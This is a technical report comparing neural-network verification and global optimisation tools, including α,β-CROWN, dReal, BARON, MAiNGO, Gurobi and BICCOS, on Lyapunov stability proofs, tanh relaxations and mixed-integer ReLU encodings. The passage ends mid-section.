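Li and colleagues summarise the speed-up over dReal as 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest ratio in their own figures is 30. They ran α,β-CROWN on Nvidia 5090 graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory. They do not state the network sizes, or the hardware and δ they used for dReal, so the ratios are hard to apply to other problems.

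α,β-CROWN took between three and four seconds on every two-state system, while dReal's times differed by a factor of more than 300. Such uniform times suggest that much of the three or four seconds was fixed overhead, such as starting the program. If so, the ratio mostly reflects how hard each problem was for dReal.

The network verifier also slowed down sharply with more states. The pole on a cart, with four states, took 21 hours. For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that V decreases along paths within a thin band just above V = 0.2. This shows that paths starting with V below 0.2 stay there, but not that they approach the equilibrium. For two other six-state systems and the rest of the quadrotor's region, they relied on gradient searches that found no counterexample. They blame the many multiplications in V̇, which linear bounds approximate poorly.

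### Where the speed comes from

The new method differs from dReal in its bounds, its hardware and the way it searches for c₁ and c₂. Li and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time, so their figures cannot show how much each contributed.

α,β-CROWN checks that every state in the box satisfies at least one of V̇ < 0, V < c₁ or V > c₂. This is equivalent to requiring V̇ < 0 whenever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, so the condition is not the cause.

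The search for the limits could matter more. Earlier work reran the whole verification for each candidate value of c₁ or c₂, and finding both limits to within 0.001 by bisection takes about twenty runs. The extended α,β-CROWN needs only one. When it finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer limit just far enough to exclude that point. The boxes it has already proved stay proved because the new condition covers fewer states. Li and colleagues do not say whether dReal's times include repeated runs. If they do, the repeated runs alone could explain much of the thirtyfold gap on path tracking, but little of the gap on the Van der Pol oscillator.

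Bounding many boxes at once on a GPU could account for much of the remaining gap, but measuring this would require running the same verifier on a CPU.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with dReal, with all experiments run on one Intel i7-6700K and no graphics processor. The task was to prove that a ReLU network stays within a given distance of the true equations of motion everywhere in a box. An engineer can then analyse the network in place of the equations and treat the difference as a bounded disturbance.

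Their method splits the box and, on each piece, replaces the equations with a first-order Taylor model. The network verifier Marabou then checks whether the network can differ too much from this model. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the method tests it on the original equations and splits the piece again if the counterexample is false. The method handles each output separately and mainly splits the inputs that make that output nonlinear.

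| System | States | Hidden neurons | New method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 192 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 26 | 4.35 s | 27.2 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 192 | 19.3 s | over 3,600 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39.4 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 192 | 69.5 s | over 3,600 s |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 192 | 94.5 s | over 3,600 s |

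They tested ten networks with 192 hidden neurons in all. dReal timed out on eight and was about 820 and 670 times slower than the new method on the other two. The new method spreads its boxes over the processor's eight cores, which can explain at most an eightfold difference. The remaining factor of roughly a hundred on those two networks comes from treating the network and the equations differently.

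This supports the view that dReal's methods, and not just its hardware, limit its performance on networks. But the factor of a hundred does not carry over directly to Lyapunov functions, because Marabou reasons about ReLU neurons exactly, while the networks of Li and colleagues use tanh and sigmoid functions and require bounds on gradients. If the factor did apply to the Van der Pol oscillator, the graphics processor and the single search would together have to account for another factor of a hundred. On path tracking the whole gap is only thirtyfold, so the factor must vary considerably between problems.

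Splitting still becomes slow without a graphics processor. To compare a network of five layers of 1,024 neurons with a compressed version of five layers of 128, Mathiesen and colleagues had to process 3.5 million boxes, which took 89 hours. Their method still returns useful partial results. For a network that predicts 50 future states of a system, it certified 99.03 per cent of the inputs and found 29 counterexamples in the rest. The dReal-based method they compared against returns a single counterexample.

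*Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper from May, describes an algorithm that checked Lyapunov functions for ReLU networks faster than α,β-CROWN on every test. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions on which it is linear, so the gradient of a Lyapunov function V is constant on each region. The algorithm lists these regions and checks them one by one. It verified an 80-neuron network in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN settled none of the properties before its time limit. The November paper on *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports that a parallel version checked valid functions in seconds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which finished second to α,β-CROWN in the 2026 verification competition, reached a one-hour limit despite running on graphics processors. The advantage depends on V being piecewise linear, so it would not extend to tanh or sigmoid networks.

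### What dReal still offers

Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can in principle handle every case that dReal can, since it also accepts conditions joined by "and" and "or". This is plausible for statements about every point in a box, which are the kind α,β-CROWN proves. dReal's theory covers more, because Gao and colleagues allow formulas to include the solutions of differential equations as functions. A user can then ask whether a system reaches an unsafe state at any moment, without first replacing continuous motion with discrete steps.

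*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to formulas that combine "there exists" with "for all". One such formula is "there exist coefficients for V such that V falls at every state", and solving it finds a Lyapunov function instead of only checking one. Global minimisation has the same form, since it seeks an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. The algorithm generates a candidate solution, searches for a counterexample and uses it to rule out further candidates.

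dReal can also write out a logical proof of its answer. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) notes that an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can easily verify such proofs. This protects against bugs in the solver, such as those that led several network verifiers to declare false statements proved.

dReal does not protect against a mistake in the formula it checks. Li and colleagues found that the code for the 2019 method forced the controller's output to zero at the origin, although the path-following system needs a nonzero output to stay there. The origin was therefore not an equilibrium, and the stability guarantee was void. They also found that Fossil 2.0, another tool for learning Lyapunov functions, omitted a condition at the edge of the region. The tool sometimes reported success for controllers that could not stabilise the system from any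 starting state the researchers tried.

For small formulas without a network, dReal can be fast enough on an ordinary processor. LyZNet used it to prove in under a millisecond that a pendulum with a simple linear controller returns to its equilibrium from every starting state. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends LyZNet and divides the work accordingly, using dReal on ordinary processors to check the quadratic function near the equilibrium and α,β-CROWN on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor to check the neural one.

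## Tanh networks in BARON and MAiNGO

BARON and MAiNGO are general-purpose global optimisers that use relaxations to bound a network, whereas iSAT and dReal use intervals. Engineers have used both optimisers on tanh networks that model a machine or a chemical process. The optimiser looks for the settings with the lowest cost or the highest yield, and must bound the network's output to prove that no better settings exist.

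Solve time can depend heavily on how the user writes tanh. On one small network, BARON finished in 21 seconds with one formula for tanh but was still running after 28 hours with an algebraically equivalent one.

### From a formula to a linear program

*BARON User Manual* (Sahinidis, 2026) describes how BARON computes a lower bound over a box. BARON breaks every formula into elementary operations, such as products, quotients, exponentials and logarithms, and adds an auxiliary variable for each intermediate result. It then bounds each operation between known convex and concave functions and replaces any curved ones with lines or planes. This gives an LP, whose minimum is the lower bound. Before splitting a box, BARON shrinks the variables' ranges where it can.

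For a sigmoid neuron, y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the operations are t = e^(−z), w = 1 + t and y = 1/w. The addition is linear, so it stays exact. The exponential and the reciprocal both curve upwards, so each lies below its chord and above its tangents.

A product of two variables needs four planes. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then w = xy satisfies

- w ≥ ay + cx − ac
- w ≥ by + dx − bd
- w ≤ by + cx − bc
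- w ≤ ay + dx − ad.

As in the Lyapunov example, each comes from a product that cannot be negative, such as (x − a)(y − c) for the first. When x and y both range over [0, 1], the planes at the centre of the box allow w to be anything from 0 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.25. Halving both ranges cuts this gap to a quarter.

The weighted sums in a network contain no products of variables, because training has fixed the weights. Some formulas for tanh are quotients, and rewriting y = p/q as yq = p introduces a product. Activation functions such as Swish, which multiplies z by its sigmoid, also contain products. So can the problem around the network, for example when a cost is a price multiplied by a quantity.

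MAiNGO uses McCormick relaxations, which apply similar rules without auxiliary variables. It starts from the inputs and carries a convex lower function and a concave upper function through the formula, one operation at a time. For a composition f(x) = φ(g(x)), suppose the functions already computed place g(x) between g₋ and g₊ at the point x. The lower function for f at x is then the smallest value of φ's convex envelope between g₋ and g₊, and the upper function is the largest value of its concave envelope there. Since tanh always increases, these values are its convex envelope at g₋ and its concave envelope at g₊.

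### Breaking up a sigmoid

The sigmoid on [−2, 2] shows how much accuracy this decomposition can lose. Its true value at z = 0 is 0.5.

The exponential e^(−z) falls from 7.389 to 0.135 over this range. At z = 0 it equals 1, but its chord equals (7.389 + 0.135)/2 = 3.762. The relaxation therefore allows any t from 1 to 3.762 and any w from 2 to 4.762.

The reciprocal y = 1/w is relaxed over w from 1.135 to 8.389. Its lower bound is the curve itself, which gives y ≥ 1/4.762 = 0.210 at w = 4.762. Its upper bound is the chord from (1.135, 0.881) to (8.389, 0.119), which gives y ≤ 0.790 at w = 2. At z = 0 the relaxation therefore allows any y from 0.21 to 0.79, which is not much tighter than the range of 0.12 to 0.88 from interval arithmetic.

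The sigmoid's own envelopes are far tighter. The concave envelope is a straight line from the left end of the curve, (−2, 0.119), to z = 0.917, where the line is tangent to the curve, and then follows the curve. The line has a slope of 0.204, so its value at z = 0 is 0.119 + 2 × 0.204 = 0.527. By symmetry, the convex envelope's value there is 0.473.

The gap at z = 0 is thus 0.58 when the solver relaxes the operations separately and 0.055 when it relaxes the sigmoid as a whole. The exponential and the reciprocal both curve sharply over these ranges, but their curvature largely cancels, so the sigmoid is close to a straight line between −2 and 2. Separate relaxations give a larger gap because they do not account for this cancellation.

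Splitting the range reduces both gaps, but it helps the envelopes more.

| Range of z | Separate operations, at z = 0 | Sigmoid's envelopes, at z = 0 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.210 to 0.790 | 0.473 to 0.527 | 11 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.393 to 0.607 | 0.4954 to 0.5046 | 23 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.470 to 0.530 | 0.4994 to 0.5006 | 47 |

The ratio keeps growing here because the sigmoid has no curvature at z = 0. Around other points, both gaps eventually shrink to about a quarter with each halving, so the ratio levels off.

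### Five ways to give a solver the same network

*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) reports the main experiment on tanh networks. Earlier published examples were tiny. For example, a 2013 study used BARON on a network with three hidden neurons.

They trained a network with 47 tanh neurons in one hidden layer to imitate a two-variable test function with several local minima. They then had BARON and MAiNGO, their own group's solver, find the network's minimum to within 0.0001, with both inputs ranging from −3 to 3. Each run used one thread of a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

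The full-space formulation of the problem includes every neuron's equations as constraints and its intermediate values as variables, for a total of 101 variables and 99 equalities. The reduced-space formulation substitutes the equations into one another, which leaves only the two inputs as variables and no equalities.

BARON did not offer tanh, so the paper tests four formulas for it. For MAiNGO, the paper also implements the envelopes of tanh, which have the same shape as the sigmoid's. The point where the straight part of an envelope touches the curve has no closed formula, so MAiNGO finds it numerically for each interval. The interval ranges in the table were calculated for this report, with x between −1 and 1, where tanh runs from −0.76 to 0.76.

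| Formula for tanh(x) | Interval range | BARON, full space | MAiNGO, reduced space |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | [−3.19, 3.19] | 1,727 s | 18.6 s |
| (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1) | [−0.76, 5.63] | 387 s | 23.1 s |
| 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) | [−0.76, 0.76] | 21.1 s | 0.73 s |
| (1 − e^(−2x))/(1 + e^(−2x)) | [−5.63, 0.76] | over 100,000 s | 10.5 s |
| tanh with its own envelopes | [−0.76, 0.76] | not available | 0.44 s |

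The formula 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) was the fastest of the four in both solvers. It contains x only once, so its interval range is exact. The other three have x in both the numerator and the denominator.

However, tightness does not fully explain BARON's times. The formulas (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1) and (1 − e^(−2x))/(1 + e^(−2x)) are mirror images, so their relaxations should be equally tight on ranges centred on zero. Yet BARON solved the problem in 387 seconds with one formula and ran out of time with the other. By then, it had completed 2.7 million iterations and closed the gap between its bounds to only 0.0003.

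The reduced-space formulation made more difference than the envelopes. With tanh's own envelopes, MAiNGO took 84 seconds in full space and 0.44 seconds in reduced space. Within the reduced space, replacing the best formula with the envelopes cut iterations from 933 to 207 but time only from 0.73 to 0.44 seconds. The envelopes improved much more on the poorer formulas.

### Width and depth

Schweidtmann and Mitsos then trained networks of different sizes on the same test function. With one hidden layer, MAiNGO's reduced-space times rose steadily with the number of neurons but stayed under 10 seconds even at 700. BARON's times showed no clear trend. It reached the time limit on networks with 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons, but performed well on the one with 700. MAiNGO's full-space version was the slowest, and Schweidtmann and Mitsos ran it only on networks with up to 100 neurons.

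Problems with a deep network took longer to solve than those with a shallow network that had at least as many neurons. For networks with 20 neurons per layer and one to six hidden layers, MAiNGO's solution time in the reduced-space formulation grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers. In the full-space formulation, most runs of both solvers reached the time limit.

One likely reason is that McCormick relaxations work forwards from the inputs. Suppose the relaxation places the value h of a first-layer neuron between 0.2 and 0.6 at some input. If two later neurons pass on h unchanged and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. But the relaxation has already replaced each neuron with its own lower and upper functions, so it allows any output from −0.4 to 0.4. Linear bound propagation would cancel the two terms and get 0. This loss can't occur in a network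 with one hidden layer, because it has no later neurons.

### A fermenter, two compressors and a chemical plant

The other three problems came from engineering. The first used a network that predicts from three operating conditions how much gluconic acid a fermentation produces. The second was to divide air between two compressors, each modelled by its own network with two hidden layers. The third used 14 networks of 10 to 20 neurons to model a plant that makes cumene, an industrial chemical.

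| Problem | Variables, full and reduced | BARON, best formula | MAiNGO, full space | MAiNGO, reduced space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermentation | 13 and 3 | 0.44 s | 0.59 s | 0.11 s |
| Compressors | 97 and 1 | 25.0 s | over 100,000 s | 0.23 s |
| Cumene plant | 794 and 5 | over 100,000 s | not tested | over 100,000 s |

MAiNGO's times are for tanh with dedicated envelopes. On the compressor problem, the reduced-space formulation made MAiNGO more than 400,000 times faster because the solver had to search over only one variable. The best division of air between the compressors used 6.20 megawatts, compared with 6.61 megawatts under the simple rule of running the larger compressor at its most efficient point.

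BARON solved the compressor problem only when tanh was written as (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1). It reached the limit with the formula that had been fastest on the test function, so a user cannot know in advance which formula will work best in BARON.

No method solved the cumene problem. BARON never improved its first lower bound. MAiNGO raised its bound slowly, but did so faster when it evaluated a single point in each box instead of running a local search, which let it process 2.3 times as many boxes. The gap was still about 100,000, against a tolerance far below 1. Schweidtmann and Mitsos suspect that the relaxations become too loose when they pass through so many networks and equations.

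### Full space or reduced space

In full space, each intermediate value is a single LP variable that must take the same value in every equation that uses it. In the example with h, this removes the false range from −0.4 to 0.4 and leaves only 0. The solver can also tighten or split the range of an intermediate value directly.

These advantages come with a larger LP on every box and more variables that the solver might split. Each intermediate value also needs a finite range, and Sahinidis warns that the bounds on the user's own variables may not provide one. According to the manual, limits such as ±10¹⁰, set "to be safe", are a common cause of slow runs. Even if the user writes the network as one long formula, BARON adds the extra variables when it breaks up the formula.

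The reduced space suits problems with few inputs. MAiNGO replaces each relaxation with a plane that touches it at the centre of the box, so its LP stays small however many neurons the network has. But it can split only the inputs, which makes it a poor fit for image classifiers.

A weak formula can also do more harm in the reduced space. On the fermentation problem with tanh written as (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), BARON took 0.44 seconds and five iterations, while MAiNGO's reduced-space version took 13,970 seconds and 49 million iterations. The solvers differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the formulation, but it shows that fewer variables do not guarantee a faster search.

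Schweidtmann, Bongartz and colleagues (2020) found in *Global optimization of Gaussian processes* that the reduced-space formulation was orders of magnitude faster than the full-space one for Gaussian processes, which predict by interpolating between data points. The advantage grew with the number of data points, because the number of variables in the full-space formulation grows with it. They also note that a mixture of the two formulations that keeps some intermediate variables is sometimes best.

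The same choice arises in local optimisation, which proves no bounds. In tests reported in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025), the full-space formulation exceeded a five-hour limit on networks with more than a few million parameters, while the reduced-space formulation solved problems with the largest networks tested. *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) describes another option, a grey box that hides the network's formula from the solver. A global optimiser cannot use a grey box because it needs the formula to build a relaxation.

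### Support for tanh since 2018

BARON users still have to rewrite tanh, at least in the modelling system GAMS. Sahinidis's documentation, *BARON*, allows multiplication, division, exponentials, logarithms, powers and absolute values, but no other functions. BARON does accept extra constraints that it uses only in its relaxation, so a user could add lines above and below tanh by hand. But lines written for the whole range would not tighten as the boxes shrink, which is when envelopes help most.

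SCIP, another global optimiser, also lacked tanh in 2018. Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) write in *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* that auxiliary variables are still the prevailing approach in such solvers. They call networks a typical case in which the many nonlinear steps weaken the relaxation, and say that such problems quickly become intractable as layers or neurons are added.

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser best known for linear and mixed-integer problems, has changed the most. Its *Nonlinear Expression Helper Functions* include tanh and the sigmoid (listed as the logistic function). According to Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints*, the solver handles nonlinear constraints by spatial branch and bound and finds the global optimum. Gurobi reports that version 13 solves mixed-integer nonlinear problems more than twice as fast as the previous version.

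Older Gurobi results need more care because version 11, by default, replaced nonlinear functions with approximations made of straight pieces. Such an approximation can lie on either side of the true curve, so a bound on the approximate network is not necessarily a bound on the real one. An AMPL forum thread started by Pratim, *GUROBIO 11*, gives the example of minimising 0.2x² + 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for x between −1 and 1. Gurobi's default settings returned 0.42602, while the true minimum is 0.42621. In Gurobi's *Student Enrollment and Non-Linear options*, the same default violated a constraint with a logistic function by 0.0003, more than the solver's tolerance. Users of version 11 could switch to an exact treatment.

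These changes make the 2018 times a poor guide to current solvers. The 505-problem comparison published with GEAR in November 2026 is a more recent test.

### Tighter relaxations of smooth neurons

Even the exact envelope of a sigmoid can be loose, because it treats the neuron's weighted sum as a single variable. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, derive the envelope of the sum and the activation together. In one example, a sigmoid neuron has z = 10x₁ + 5x₂ − 10, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, z is 0 and the output is 0.5. The ordinary envelope, taken over z from −10 to 5, allows an output of up to 0.74 there. The joint envelope is exact at every corner of the box, so it allows only 0.5.

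Their formula recursively removes one input at a time and needs at most one ordinary envelope per input. It covers S-shaped activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, as well as convex ones such as the ReLU. A solver can use it to find linear constraints that cut off false values. It treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't remove the looseness between neurons that share inputs.

Zha and colleagues give up convexity instead. They enclose a function between two sums of one-variable functions, whose exact minimum is easy to find by minimising each term separately. For example, when x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1,

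x₁² + x₂² ≤ (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 2x₁² + 2x₂².

At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the upper limit equals the true value of 1, while the McCormick relaxation allows 2. The lower limit of 0.5 is looser than McCormick's, which is exact there. In tests by Zha and colleagues, which included networks, the new relaxations could be consistently tighter than McCormick's, but they took longer to compute. Zha and colleagues leave open whether using them would speed up a global optimiser.

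Network verifiers have moved towards bounding activation functions with adjustable lines. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) presents SLiR, a method that works for almost any activation function f. It picks a slope m and shifts a line with that slope up until it lies above the curve over the neuron's input range. The line's intercept is then the largest value of f(z) − mz on that range. For tanh and the sigmoid, this maximum is at an end of the range or where the curve's slope is m, so the method only has to compare the values at a few points.

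On [−2, 2], the sigmoid has slope m = 0.2 at z = ±0.962. The largest of the four candidate values is 0.531, at z = 0.962, so the line 0.531 + 0.2z is a valid upper bound. At z = 0, this bound is 0.531, slightly above the envelope's 0.527. SLiR then tunes the slopes as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. When f is too complicated for this calculation, SLiR first bounds it with straight pieces guaranteed to lie above and below it.

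Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on classifiers of handwritten digits. Both methods computed bounds with tuned slopes, without branch and bound, on four processor cores. The table shows how many of 100 images each method proved safe when every pixel could change by 8/255 of its full range.

| Activation | Network | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | six layers of 500 neurons | 33 | 33 |
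| tanh | six layers of 500 neurons | 20 | 21 |
| GELU | convolutional | 70 | 75 |
| Mish | convolutional | 6 | 66 |

On the sigmoid and tanh networks, SLiR gained almost nothing and took longer, because α-CROWN already has linear bounds designed for those functions. These networks are much larger than those of Schweidtmann and Mitsos, but each proof here covers only a small box around one image and needs only the sign of a margin, not the exact minimum.

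Network verifiers can have the same weakness as BARON. α-CROWN, for example, has no bounding lines designed for Mish, which is z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)), so it breaks the function into elementary operations and bounds each one separately. This loosens the bounds and makes the network deeper and therefore slower to bound. On the Mish network, α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds, compared with 6,213 for SLiR, and proved one eleventh as many images safe.

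## ReLU networks given to mixed-integer solvers

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, unlike a tanh neuron, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 can select between them. With one such binary variable per neuron, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe a ReLU network exactly. A generic solver such as Gurobi can then search for the true minimum of the network's output, and some network verifiers still call such a solver for part of their work.

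### One binary variable per neuron

Consider a neuron with output a and an input z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. The encoding from the three-neuron example is a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud and a ≤ z − l(1 − d), where d is 0 or 1. If d = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The constraints allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

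The solver begins by letting every d take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an LP. If the LP's bound is too weak, the solver picks a d with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and solves an LP for each.

### What loose limits do to the LP

For each neuron, this LP is the triangle relaxation between l and u, so wider limits give a weaker bound. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLU neurons, which have inputs z and −z and outputs a and b, where z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. The network's output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5.

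If the solver uses the limits −M and M for both neurons, the chords are a ≤ (z + M)/2 and b ≤ (M − z)/2. They add up to M whatever z is, so the LP's lower bound on y is −M.

| Limits | First LP bound | Bound after fixing one neuron | LPs needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | −4 | not needed | 1 |
| ±5 | −5 | −4.5 | 3 |
| ±8 | −8 | −6 | 7 |
| ±1,000 | −1,000 | −502 | 7 |

With limits of ±8, the LP allows z = 0 with both binary variables at 1/2. Each neuron can then output 4, although both true outputs are 0. The table applies to a solver that never updates its limits. If the solver recomputed them after fixing the first neuron, the sign of z would also determine the second neuron's state, and three LPs would be enough even with initial limits of ±1,000.

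Some early encodings used the larger of −l and u as the limit on both sides. This matters for a neuron with a lopsided range, though Bunel and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse. If z lies between −1 and 9, the chord allows an output of up to 0.9 at z = 0. With limits of ±9, it allows up to 4.5.

### Why splitting neurons always finishes

Once the solver has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear on the remaining piece and the LP is exact. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ such pieces, so the search ends after a finite number of LPs, though possibly far too many to solve in practice. With 120 unstable neurons, 2ᵏ is about 10³⁶.

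Splitting the inputs gives no such guarantee, because a box can only have sides parallel to the axes, while the boundary between a neuron's two states usually runs at an angle. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, let z = x₁ − x₂, and let

y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) − z.

This y is 0 everywhere. Splitting on the sign of z proves this immediately, because the LP's upper bound is 0 in both branches. If the solver splits the inputs instead, z takes both signs in every box of side h on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the LP's upper bound there is h/2. Repeated halving therefore needs 64 boxes of side 1/64 along the diagonal, as well as the boxes to either side, to prove that y < 0.01, and it can never prove that y ≤ 0.

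The difference grows with the number of inputs. In five dimensions, a boundary of this kind can cross about 64⁴ (17 million) boxes of the same width. But input splitting often does better than this suggests, because smaller boxes tighten the bounds on every neuron at once.

### SMT solvers and mixed-integer solvers as branch and bound

By 2018, researchers had applied SMT solvers, mixed-integer solvers and purpose-built verifiers to ReLU networks. Bunel and colleagues showed that these seemingly unrelated methods were all forms of branch and bound that differed in how they bounded and split each subproblem.

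| Method | How it bounds a piece | What it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, an SMT solver | LP with a ≤ u in place of the chord | neurons that keep violating their constraint |
| Planet, Ehlers's SMT-based tool | LP with the triangle relaxation | neurons, without ranking them |
| Mixed-integer solver | LP with d between 0 and 1 | binary variables |
| ReluVal, a network verifier | linear bounds in terms of the inputs | inputs |

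Reluplex looks the least like branch and bound. It keeps a trial value for every variable, even if some contradict each other, and repairs one contradiction at a time. When a neuron needs repair too often, Reluplex treats its two states as separate cases. Its relaxation is weaker than Planet's triangle relaxation. In the running example, it gives y ≥ −8, no better than interval arithmetic, while the triangle gives the exact minimum of −4.

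Bunel and colleagues treated the methods as one algorithm, which let them exchange parts between methods. They tested the combinations on a single processor core. One set of tests used networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. There were 188 properties to settle, with a limit of two hours each. Reluplex, the best of the older methods, settled 79 per cent. A new method that split the inputs settled 98 per cent within one hour and matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. It chose each split by quickly estimating how much every possible input split would raise the lower bound.

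Much of the gain came from recomputing every neuron's bounds after each split. A version that split on neurons and used the same relaxation as Planet settled far more properties than Planet. It took 1.69 seconds per piece, compared with Planet's 0.0015 seconds, but needed far fewer pieces. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because they used Gurobi for their LPs while Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free solver that may be slower.

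The results were very different for image classifiers with 784 inputs and 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. The version that split neurons and recomputed all limits with LPs solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. Reluplex and Planet also solved none, and the method that split inputs solved only some. The best method overall used limits that were quick to compute and scored every neuron in one backward pass by how much splitting it would probably raise the bound.

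The generic solver was competitive throughout, provided it was given good bounds. Gurobi with the binary encoding was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller classifier, and it beat every other method on synthetic networks whose neurons were highly correlated. When Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi the ReLUs directly and left the relaxation to it, the solver returned several false counterexamples on a network that predicts vehicle collisions.

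### The single-neuron limit on trained networks

Tighter limits cannot remove the error that comes from relaxing each neuron separately. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured this error on trained networks. They solved two LPs for every neuron to get the tightest limits that the triangle relaxation allows, and then solved the final LP exactly. No method that relaxes neurons one at a time, without splitting, can give tighter bounds on the output. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

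They measured robust error, the share of test images that a network mislabels, either unchanged or after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs give an upper bound. The table shows three classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method in the last column is a form of linear bound propagation.

| Training | Allowed pixel change | Found by attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best single-neuron LP | Fast method |
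|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| To make proofs easy | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the mixed-integer solver proved that the error was at most 34.4 per cent, while the best LP proved a bound of only 61.6 per cent. The LP therefore failed to verify at least 27 per cent of the test images that the solver had proved safe. The true share may be larger, because the solver had a one-hour limit per image and left many undecided. Solving the LPs exactly improved the bound by only about ten percentage points over the fast method.

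The last row shows that the gap depends heavily on training. That network was trained to have a low error bound under the same kind of relaxation, and the LP came within three points of the exact answer.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest pixel change that each method could prove harmless, using ten images from each of two data sets. On the digit classifiers with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest successful attacks changed pixels by 1.5 to 5 times as much as the LP could prove safe. The true threshold lies between the two, so weak attacks could account for part of the gap.

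Later methods passed the limit by relaxing several neurons together, splitting neurons or adding cutting planes. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) compares all three approaches on convolutional networks. For two networks trained on attacked images, the table gives the share of images each method proved safe. The last row gives the highest share any method could prove safe, because attacks have found counterexamples for the other images.

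| Method | What it adds | Digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA | joint relaxation of several neurons | 44.5% | 38.0% |
| β-CROWN | neuron splitting | 71.0% | 47.5% |
| GCP-CROWN | neuron splitting and a generic solver's cuts | 70.5% | 49.0% |
| BICCOS | neuron splitting and cuts inferred during the search | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Upper limit | | 76.5% | 65.0% |

PRIMA's figures come from earlier published tests. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are parts of the verifier α,β-CROWN, and each had 200 seconds per image.

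### Cuts from a generic solver and cuts from the search

The inequality that lowered the bound on the three-neuron network from 1.25 to 0.5 was a cutting plane, or cut. It tightened the LP without excluding anything the network can actually do. Mixed-integer solvers generate cuts automatically, using rules that apply to any problem with whole-number variables.

GCP-CROWN gives the network to a mixed-integer solver, collects the cuts it finds, and adds them to linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. The bounding no longer needs an LP solver, but finding the cuts still depends on the generic mixed-integer solver. The mixed-integer program grows with the network, so on large networks the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts.

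Zhou and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks from the annual verification competition. The oval22 networks are small enough for the solver, while the other three benchmarks include networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The numbers are counts of properties proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With the solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
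| cifar100-tinyimagenet 2022 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 94 |
| cifar100 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduce, gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the search proves the property for every input at which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

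d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cut, this constraint excludes some behaviour the network can actually produce, but only behaviour already proved safe. It also rules out fractional values such as d₁ = d₃ = 0.4, so it can tighten an LP even when the search has fixed neither neuron.

On its own, the cut is useless in the tree that produced it. If the search split neuron 1 first and then neuron 3, every other branch already has one of the two switched on, and the constraint holds there automatically. BICCOS has two remedies:

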